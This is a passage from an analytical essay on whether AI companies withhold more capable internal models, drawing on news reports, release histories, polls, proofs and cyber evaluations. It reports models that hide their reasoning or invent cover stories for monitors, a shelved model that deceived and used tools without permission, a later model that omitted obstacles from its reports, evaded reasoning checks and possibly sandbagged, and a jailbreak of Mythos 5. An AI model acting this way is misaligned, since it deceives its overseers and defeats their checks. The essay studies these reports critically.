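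Shlegeris sees another way the public could come to understand less about how advanced AI is, even if companies keep releasing products quickly. Finished applications earn higher profit margins than direct access to a model. If companies increasingly sell only applications, outsiders will be able to judge what the applications produce but will learn less about the underlying model.

### The Axios report

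*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. The sources said both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful than what they've already released publicly". Many employees no longer believe these models can be made safe enough to release. According to the sources, the models are difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for the people monitoring them.

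The sources described a debate about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and whether to train new ones at all. Mills writes that the internal models do not yet surpass people at nearly everything, and the sources did not claim that they do.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if that hurt the company. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that its unreleased models are far more powerful. This is weak evidence for the claim, since a company about to launch a product would have little reason to deny having something better. Exame points out that neither company announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra to professional users only a week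 earlier.

With more than two dozen sources, Axios is unlikely to have been misled by one or two people with a grudge. But sources familiar with the debate may not have used the models, and some of them worked outside the two companies. Frightened employees are also more likely to call a journalist than contented ones, so the sources could all be sincere and still be unrepresentative of the thousands of people who work at the companies.

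### Is it hype?

Sceptics suspect that such warnings are a kind of advertising. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) calls the report "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt) and claims in its headline that the insiders "Want Everyone Leashed", but offers little argument beyond that. The more sceptical participants in the interview study had made a better case months earlier. They noted that companies dependent on investors have a reason to exaggerate what they can do.

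Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also dismissed fears about dangerous models as a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. But he said the AI companies should be shut down if their models proved unsafe. Nvidia sells most of the chips involved, so his reassurance is no more impartial than the AI companies' warnings.

The charge of hype fits the companies' official announcements better than it fits this report. The sources also complained that their executives were out of touch with the risks and might put profit before safety, which a marketing department would be unlikely to leak. The report also did not obviously help Anthropic, which had recently sold shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a Yahoo Finance report that the shares fell below their original price for the first time in premarket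 trading that morning, though the fall could have had other causes. Employees may still exaggerate without any commercial motive, because people who work on something every day tend to think it is important.

### What the sources did not measure

The more serious weakness of the Axios report is that it contains no measurements. It also does not name the internal models or say which released models the sources were comparing them with. The comparison matters because OpenAI had just released a stronger model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work. If a source spoke to Axios in October and was comparing an internal model with GPT-6 Astra, the gap they described had partly closed by the time the report appeared.

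Mills cites some public achievements as evidence, including mathematical proofs by unreleased models and the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. These show that unreleased models can do remarkable things, but not that a released model would have failed at the same tasks. In the Hugging Face attack, a more capable unreleased model worked alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale the same month.

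Charnock and colleagues warn that the abilities of the strongest unreleased models may be especially hard to assess, and with them the harm that thieves could do with a stolen copy. Two days before the Axios report, however, OpenAI published something close to a measurement. In an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gave figures for how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, using a set of the company's own code that the models had not seen. The measure is

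log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or fragment of one) that actually came next. A lower figure is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero if the text were completely predictable.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics when the company moved to one that scored about 0.76. Raising e to the power of a model's score gives the number of equally likely tokens it was, in effect, choosing between on average. That number was about 2.5 for GPT-4 and 2.1 for the later model.

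Microsoft's own MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same data, which Microsoft described as in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. This puts the mathematics model about 0.06 ahead of that base model, or three-quarters of the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By November, GPT-6.2 had narrowed the gap or closed it. But OpenAI's graph also includes a newer internal model that is better still, according to Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

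OpenAI does have a stronger base model than the ones it sells. It is unclear whether that model is "far more powerful", because perplexity is a poor guide to the size of a gap in ability. Zvi notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later and was much more capable. Most of the improvement in those years came from training after pretraining, which perplexity does not capture, as Pachocki acknowledges. Part of the recent acceleration may not be real. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, is concerned that the shape of the graph could come from how OpenAI measured it. Zvi doubts this but does not rule it out.

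In the essay, Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, and he writes about this as still to come. OpenAI's best finished model in November was therefore probably above 0.70. If so, its log-perplexity was at most about 0.06 below the mathematics model's.

Anthropic, the other company in the Axios report, has not published a comparable figure. Zvi has urged it to do so, but he thinks securities law may have prevented it, because the company was in a quiet period until 14 December after selling its shares.

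## Does the timing of releases follow public acceptance?

OpenAI says it releases its models step by step so that society has time to adapt, a policy it calls *iterative deployment*. If people adapt to AI by using it, a company has a reason to release each model early. Some outsiders suspect that companies withhold finished capabilities until the public is ready to accept them. People often treat OpenAI's statement as an admission of this, although the two imply nearly opposite release timing.

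### What OpenAI says about its own timing

OpenAI set out its policy of gradual release in 2023 in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than people. The company wanted to release successively more powerful systems because a gradual transition "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening". OpenAI argued that people could then see the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, and governments could regulate, while mistakes would still do fairly little harm.

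Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has often repeated the argument. "Society is capable of adapting," he told TIME in May 2023. In *Ten years*, an essay on OpenAI's first decade, he called iterative deployment one of the company's best decisions, though controversial at the time. He sounded more worried on *The Tonight Show*. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman admits AI might be moving too fast*, he was uneasy about the rate of change and wanted people to have time to adapt and give their input.

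These statements are good evidence of how OpenAI justifies its releases but weaker evidence of its motives, since the policy also suits a company that wants to sell its models quickly. OpenAI's commitment would be easier to believe if the company had given up revenue to let people adapt.

The weak claim could also turn into the strong one. Suppose a company's best model improves by 20 ECI points a year, but its managers think the public can cope with only 10. To stay within that limit, they would have to hold back 10 points after one year and 20 after two. OpenAI writes in *Our principles* that "society and technology co-evolve, and that requires time", which could justify such a delay. But OpenAI doesn't say it is delaying anything for that reason.

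### What each explanation predicts

If a company were waiting for public acceptance before releasing a model, the model would already be finished and have passed its safety tests, and the company would have enough chips to run it for customers. Managers would track public opinion and release the model largely unchanged once the public was more accepting.

If competition drives timing, releases should cluster around rivals' launches, whatever people think of AI. A company worried about misuse or safety would specifically hold back the dangerous abilities until it had fixed a fault or built a safeguard. A shortage of chips would lead to a small or expensive service at first, then wider access once the company had more chips or a cheaper version of the model. Legal reasons are easiest to check because access should change on the date of an order or licence.

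These explanations overlap, because managers may care about public opinion only when angry customers leave or angry voters demand regulation. The strong claim adds to the other explanations only if public opinion delayed a model that the company could otherwise have released.

### Six cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually convincing text, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later said that the company had worried about malicious uses and had treated its models with outsized caution. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes that account. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argues that the gradual release was already iterative deployment,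 and that many safety experts welcomed it given what they knew then. OpenAI also said in 2019 that it wanted to give researchers time to discuss the implications, which fits the weak claim. But it spent those months looking for misuse and reported no strong evidence of it, and there is no sign that it was waiting for public approval. Waiting much longer would have achieved little, because two recent graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August.

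Google announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google had let only small groups of people try a limited version of LaMDA. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that December that the company had to be more cautious than a small start-up because its reputation was at greater risk. Less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, Google opened access to Bard, a chatbot based on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed less computing power. Dean's remark is fairly good evidence that the expected public reaction had mattered. But Americans were not becoming more relaxed about AI, and by summer 2023 many more of them were worried. The obvious change was the success of a rival's chatbot, which may also have shown Google that people would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes. The dates alone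 don't show whether Google was responding to that lesson, to the fear of losing customers, or to both.

The case closest to the strong claim involves a tool for catching people who pass off ChatGPT's writing as their own. It slightly alters how ChatGPT chooses words, which leaves a statistical pattern, or watermark, that a detector can find. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the tool had been ready for about a year, and that OpenAI had surveyed people about it. In a worldwide survey, people favoured a detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival's product did not. OpenAI also gave other reasons for withholding the tool, including that people could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text, and that the tool might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.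 Opinion research therefore probably affected a release decision, but the general public wanted the tool, and the objections came from customers who might leave. The tool was also a restraint on ChatGPT, so the case is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would hold back a more capable model.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in June it released a reduced version, Fable 5, to the public. This fits the misuse explanation well, because Anthropic held back the abilities hackers would find most useful and sold the rest. A model as large as Mythos may also be expensive to run, but cost alone would not explain why the public version is worse specifically at cyber operations. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the strongest cyber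 features stayed with a small group of trusted testers, and that selected organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow "in the coming days". That delay is far too short for the public to get used to the model.

The export controls of June 2026 are the clearest example of a government changing when people could use a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, without details of the security concern. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer late that night to be sure of complying. The government had reportedly acted after Amazon told it about a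 jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5. According to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), the White House was concerned about China getting access.

The government also restored access by letter. From 26 June, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos again as trusted partners, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A second letter, on 30 June, stated that exports of Fable or Mythos no longer needed a licence. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days from start to finish. Anthropic had not sought the delay. Bove relays a Politico report that the company had resisted government requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The order named only those two models. The America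 First Policy Institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June without facing controls, so Anthropic's staff may have had access to a stronger model during the dispute.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the other main fault as part of a trade-off, in which the model gave up on tasks less often than before but was more likely to carry on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving its predecessor.

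Safety is the best explanation for the cancellation, but it may not fully explain the November release. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault similar to one OpenAI had found in GPT-6.1, and in some tests it was better at evading checks on its written reasoning. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI claimed to beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Competition may therefore have affected the date. Bad publicity about AI agents that had broken into outside systems may have made OpenAI more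 careful in September, but nothing suggests that the public had become more accepting by November.

The table shows how well each explanation fits. "Strong" means that the company's or government's stated reason, or the timing itself, clearly fits the explanation. "Some" means partial or indirect evidence, and a dash means little or none.

| Case | Public acceptance | Competition | Misuse and safety | Cost and compute | Law and government |
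|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | — | — | Strong | — | — |
| LaMDA and Bard, 2021–2023 | Some | Strong | Some | Some | — |
| Text watermark, to August 2024 | Some | Strong | Some | — | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | — | — | Strong | Some | — |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 controls, June 2026 | — | — | Strong | — | Strong |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Some | — | Strong | — | — |
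| GPT-6.2 Astra released, November 2026 | — | Some | Some | — | — |

These cases are all public, which biases the comparison against the strong claim, because a company that held a model back to avoid alarming people would be unlikely to announce it. However, the recent disclosure lags that outsiders can date are only a month or two long, and companies spend much of that time testing and preparing the model. That leaves little time for a deliberate wait, at least for models that are eventually released.

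Models that are never released are harder to judge. The sources in the November 2026 Axios report did not describe anyone waiting for public acceptance. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* reports that one option under discussion is to release future models only to a limited group of business and research users. If Anthropic did withhold a model to its own disadvantage, as it has said it might, people would reasonably ask whether safety was the real reason, and test results would be more convincing than a press statement.

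### Polls and release dates

If companies wait for public acceptance, they should release new models more slowly when the public is more worried. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share answering "more concerned" was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then rose to 52% in the summer of 2023.

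The next table compares four of these surveys with the time between OpenAI's main releases, using dates from Epoch AI's model list where possible. It covers only OpenAI because the claim is about a single company's decisions, and an industry-wide figure would mix in its rivals' decisions.

| Pew survey | More concerned than excited | OpenAI releases before and after the survey | Days between them |
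|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 104 |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo | 237 |
| August 2024 | 51% | GPT-4o and the preview of o1 | 122 |
| June 2025 | 50% | o3 and GPT-5 | 113 |

The first two rows fit the acceptance claim, since concern rose and the next interval was more than twice as long. After that, the interval fell by half while concern hardly moved. Across all rows, the correlation is about 0.5, in the direction expected under the claim. But with only four points, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, nearly half the time.

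OpenAI's releases then became much more frequent. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, it averaged 219 days between main releases, counting GPT-4o, o1 and o3, or 146 days if GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.5 are included. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the average was 52 days. Pew's figures up to June 2025 contain no fall in concern that would explain this change.

Releases appear to have accelerated mostly because each one is a smaller step. GPT-5 scored 24 ECI points more than GPT-4, or about 10 points a year. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points more than GPT-5 after eight and a half months, or nearly 12 points a year. OpenAI's public models were therefore improving only slightly faster than before, but in steps of about 1.6 points instead of 4 to 6. This pattern is consistent with iterative deployment, but also with a company trying not to look behind rivals that release something every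 few weeks.

The result also depends on which poll one uses. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025. Pew found that the share of American adults who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in the summer of 2023 to 34% in early 2025. By either measure, acceptance increased as releases sped up, which someone could cite to support the strong claim, but they could also use Pew's question about concern to argue the reverse.

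The interval between releases also doesn't show how long a company held each model back. A company could release a model every month after keeping each one for a year. The release lag would be a better measure, but there are too few reliable dates to compare with the polls. The known dates don't support the claim. OpenAI held GPT-4 for about seven months when fewer than 40% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI. Worry was much higher when GPT-5.6 and other later models came out, but none of them is known to have been held that long.

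Even a strong correlation over many years would not show that opinion causes the delays. Releases also change opinion, and ChatGPT itself probably caused much of the rise in concern between the surveys of 2022 and 2023. A third factor could affect both opinion and release dates. For example, if an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, people will worry more, and the developer may delay its next model to fix the fault even if it never looks at a poll. Companies may also react to private surveys of their own customers, which outsiders can't compare with release dates.

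### Documents that would settle it

Internal records would be much better evidence than polls. To prove the strong claim, they would have to show that managers postponed a particular model because of how they expected the public to feel, even though it had already passed the company's safety review, the company had enough chips to offer it, and there was no legal obstacle. A launch plan that tied the release date to a survey result would be especially convincing, as would a later decision to release the model, essentially unchanged, because opinion had improved.

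Such records can exist. In the watermark case, OpenAI surveyed people about an unreleased tool, and the results reached a newspaper. Courts and legislatures can demand internal emails and question executives under oath. Records could also count against the claim, for example if they showed that managers moved a launch forward because a rival was about to announce something.

An email that said only "society isn't ready" would prove very little about whether releases follow public acceptance, because the phrase could mean at least two things: that the public doesn't yet accept AI, or that society isn't yet protected against its misuse. In *Our principles*, OpenAI gives examples of the second kind of preparation, such as securing open-source software before AI gets better at attacking it and preparing defences against new pathogens. If a company delayed a release until hospitals had repaired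 their software, the repairs would take just as long even if everyone were enthusiastic about AI.

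## How much can be learned from what companies publish?

Outsiders rarely see an AI company's internal records and mostly have to judge it by what it chooses to publish. A company can claim almost anything about a model nobody else can use, so it helps to ask how hard each claim would be to fake. A mathematical proof is the best evidence by that standard, followed by a test that outsiders ran, a figure the company measured itself, and an executive's forecast.

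### A proof that anyone can check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day the non-profit that develops Lean and a group that maintains a library of Lean mathematics certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

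No human can read a proof that long. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that mathematicians trust it anyway because a small program called the kernel checks each step against basic axioms of logic. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

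The obvious place for a mistake was the claim at the top of the Lean file, because Lean checks that an argument proves that claim but can't check that the claim is the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools compared Alpöge's claim with the standard Lean version of the hypothesis and found that they matched.

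The proof is less informative about hidden models. Alpöge dates the discovery to 15 November, five days before he announced it, so some version of Claude was good enough by then. IBTimes Australia says he used an internal version, but it had earlier reported, in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, that the announcement did not name the version. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*, Anthropic had said in August that an unreleased Claude had improved a result related to the hypothesis. Alpöge therefore probably used an unreleased model, but if he used one that was already on sale, the proof reveals nothing about Anthropic's hidden models.

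It is also unclear how much of the work Claude did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. One technique in that proof fails for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations. By his account, Claude calculated how many were needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits he does not yet understand all of them. Someone with less mathematical judgement might have made no progress with the same model.

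OpenAI's mathematics varies more in how easy it is to check. In September it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and Computational Complexity (2026) reports that the company wrote the whole result in Lean. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. A cautious reader would count only the results with Lean proofs for now. Tristan Buckmaster took similar care with his and Alpöge's work on related fluid problems. He said they had made three results public with Lean proofs but held back another because the computer had not finished checking it.

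A correct solution may already have been published. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had only found existing papers he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The claim was refuted quickly because anyone could look up the papers.

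Companies also choose which proofs to publish. Pachocki writes in OpenAI's November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the company has been giving its models open problems for more than a year, but he doesn't say how many they failed to solve. If OpenAI tried 1,000 problems to get 700 results, its model would be extremely reliable. Getting 700 results from 100,000 problems would still be impressive, but the model would have failed more than 99% of the time.

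### A test that outsiders ran

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no planted route to the goal, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

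Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no network login. It had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research part of the network. AISI gave it the goal but no hints.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | — | — |

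Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out a run that an unrelated fault cut short.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching for intruders. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. A mistake in setting up the router let the models impersonate computers inside the network, so they started with more access than AISI intended.

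Other limits may have made the models look weaker than they are, so success in such tests is usually better evidence than failure. AISI said that a bigger token budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all improve the results. In AISI's earlier tests, Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. That model also failed Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

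To fake the Zero Energy result, OpenAI would have needed AISI's help or advance knowledge of the network. But the two models that passed were already on sale, so outsiders can't use the test to judge OpenAI's newer internal models. They can use it to check one of the company's earlier claims. In August, before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cyber risk. One way to reach that level is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. AISI's results support OpenAI's rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The company's warning was about right, and it came more than three months before this confirmation.

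A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In his review of the GPT-6.2 system card, Zvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. It also did slightly worse on some general biology tests, and he worries that it might have been *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose, though the lower scores alone can't confirm that.

### One model, two scores

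Even a test run honestly by an outside group can give one model two very different scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the *harness*, the software that shows the model each puzzle, manages its notes and passes on its moves. ARC Prize got the lower score with its standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, so that is the score to compare with other companies' models. It got the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with. That score is probably closer to what OpenAI's own engineers can get from Astra.

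A company can extend its lead without training a new model if it improves its harness, the software around the model, and keeps it private. Its engineers can then do more with a released model than customers can. An outsider who tests the same model with ordinary software will miss that part of the lead.

### When a test runs out of questions

A score of 99.9% leaves almost no room for a better model to show that it is better. The ECI formula shows how much information this loses. Suppose a company's internal model is 10 points ahead of its released one, which is about eight and a half months of progress at the recent rate. On a test with the slope Epoch found for the original ARC-AGI puzzles (0.21), the expected scores are:

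| Released model | Internal model, 10 points ahead |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 90% | 98.7% |
| 98% | 99.75% |

In the last row, the stronger model leads by fewer than two questions in a hundred. On a 100-question test, the weaker model would get full marks by luck about 13% of the time. A perfect score therefore sets a minimum for a model's ability but no maximum.

Zero Energy has already reached this limit. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate is probably above 78%. GPT-6 Astra's result is almost the same, but GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less per success.

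Questions that are too hard also fail to show differences between models. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on its Hard challenges rose from 17% with Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved an Elite challenge. The Elite challenges will not help measure progress until a model solves one.

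### Figures that companies measure themselves

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. If that is right, it is important, because a company whose AI leads its research could develop capabilities beyond those the public sees. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led. The company could exaggerate the figure without lying, by defining "led" generously.

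The rise is more informative than the 26%, as long as Anthropic kept the same definition and rating method. Even then, the figure would not show whether Claude led the most important research or mostly routine work.

Charnock and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. This does not necessarily mean that research went four times as fast. If half of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments to run, and the model makes the other half four times as fast, then

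overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6

Giving outsiders access to data can make a company's published figures more believable. METR could examine some of Anthropic's data when it reviewed the company's research, though Anthropic decided what the public saw.

### Forecasts

An executive's forecast is the easiest evidence to fake because nobody can check it when it is made. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Sam Altman set OpenAI the goals of "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It had defined the intern as a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, where each task would take a skilled person a few days. Because OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged the result, its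 success is weak evidence about whether it will meet the 2028 date.

Pachocki's forecast is harder to test. He writes that a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, so he would not be wrong if none came that year. But he has seen OpenAI's unreleased models solve mathematical problems that he and his colleagues had long thought about, so his forecast shows that someone with inside knowledge takes the possibility seriously.

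Progress will not necessarily be slower than the companies predict. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts of cyber ability during 2026, and the models still improved faster than it predicted. Some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The month before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

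### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

AI companies need a lot of money, and investors pay more for a company that seems to be ahead. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*. Rumours of a remarkable internal model can also help a company recruit, since many researchers want to work with the best tools.

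The timing of the Riemann announcement shows how hard it is to identify a motive. Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the proof, and wrote that there was "a constraint to respect". He published it the day after the shares began trading. Hype does not explain the delay very well, because an announcement before the sale would have done more to attract buyers, though the news could still have supported the share price afterwards. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said that a cynical reading of it was false.

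Companies have equally real reasons to understate what their models can do. Describing a strong model alerts rivals and may encourage them to copy it once it goes on sale. The company may also attract stricter regulation, or have to adopt expensive safeguards under its own policy. An admission that exposes a company to these consequences is more believable than a boast. When OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level, Zvi praised the company for not dodging the question.

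These motives change how far a statement should move a reader's estimate. If p is the reader's estimate beforehand, a is the chance of seeing the statement if the claim is true, and b is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false, then

new estimate = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has an unreleased model a year ahead of public models. A company eager to impress investors might hint at such a model 90% of the time if it had one and 60% of the time if it did not, so a hint should raise the estimate only to 60%. A secretive company might hint 10% of the time if it had the model and 5% of the time if it did not, so a hint should raise the estimate to 67%. Silence from the secretive company should lower the estimate only from 50% to 49%.

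Now suppose the company publishes a verified result that it would have a 30% chance of having if it had the model and a 1% chance if it did not. The estimate should rise to 97%. All these probabilities are invented, but they show why readers who know a company's motives should often change their minds less in response to what it says, rather than assume the opposite.

Legal liability also makes some statements more reliable. In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Zvi quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, which says the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the prospectus is a better guide to Anthropic's plans than Amodei's call.

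### What silence tells

AI companies used to publish more about how they built their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and training compute. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out both, citing competition and safety. Epoch AI has to mark some of its training estimates as speculative because figures like these are missing.

Flerov learned something from the absence of papers on fission because physicists had normally published such work. AI companies now normally keep quiet about their training methods, so silence reveals little about any one of them. A company may be silent because it is far ahead and has a method to protect, or because it has fallen behind and doesn't want investors to find out.

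A company's silence is more informative when other companies have started to publish. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that OpenAI's November essay gave figures that companies usually treat as trade secrets. Microsoft soon published a score for its own model, but Anthropic did not. Nathan Calvin, whom Zvi quotes, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report contains Anthropic's equivalent scores, and argues that OpenAI's decision to publish shows the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive.

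The legal limits that follow a share sale may explain Anthropic's silence for now. If it published a number soon after leaving it out of its prospectus, investors could challenge the omission in court. This explanation will become less convincing if the company says nothing for months after its quiet period ends.

### What OpenAI's essay left out

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he considered shared safety measures more important. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within it until they can better understand and monitor their models. The essay does not reveal the training data or compute behind the scores, so a rival would learn how far OpenAI had got but not how it got there.

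In the essay, Pachocki also attributes the faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the work. He adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. This account is more modest than one might expect from a company trying to advertise its automated research.

Outsiders can't check the scores, because the test text is OpenAI's private code. Comparing companies is also difficult, because each may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose model A divides a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80, while model B divides it into 850 tokens and has 0.90. Model A has the better score per token, but its total error is 800, against 765 for model B. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies might need to report bits per byte:

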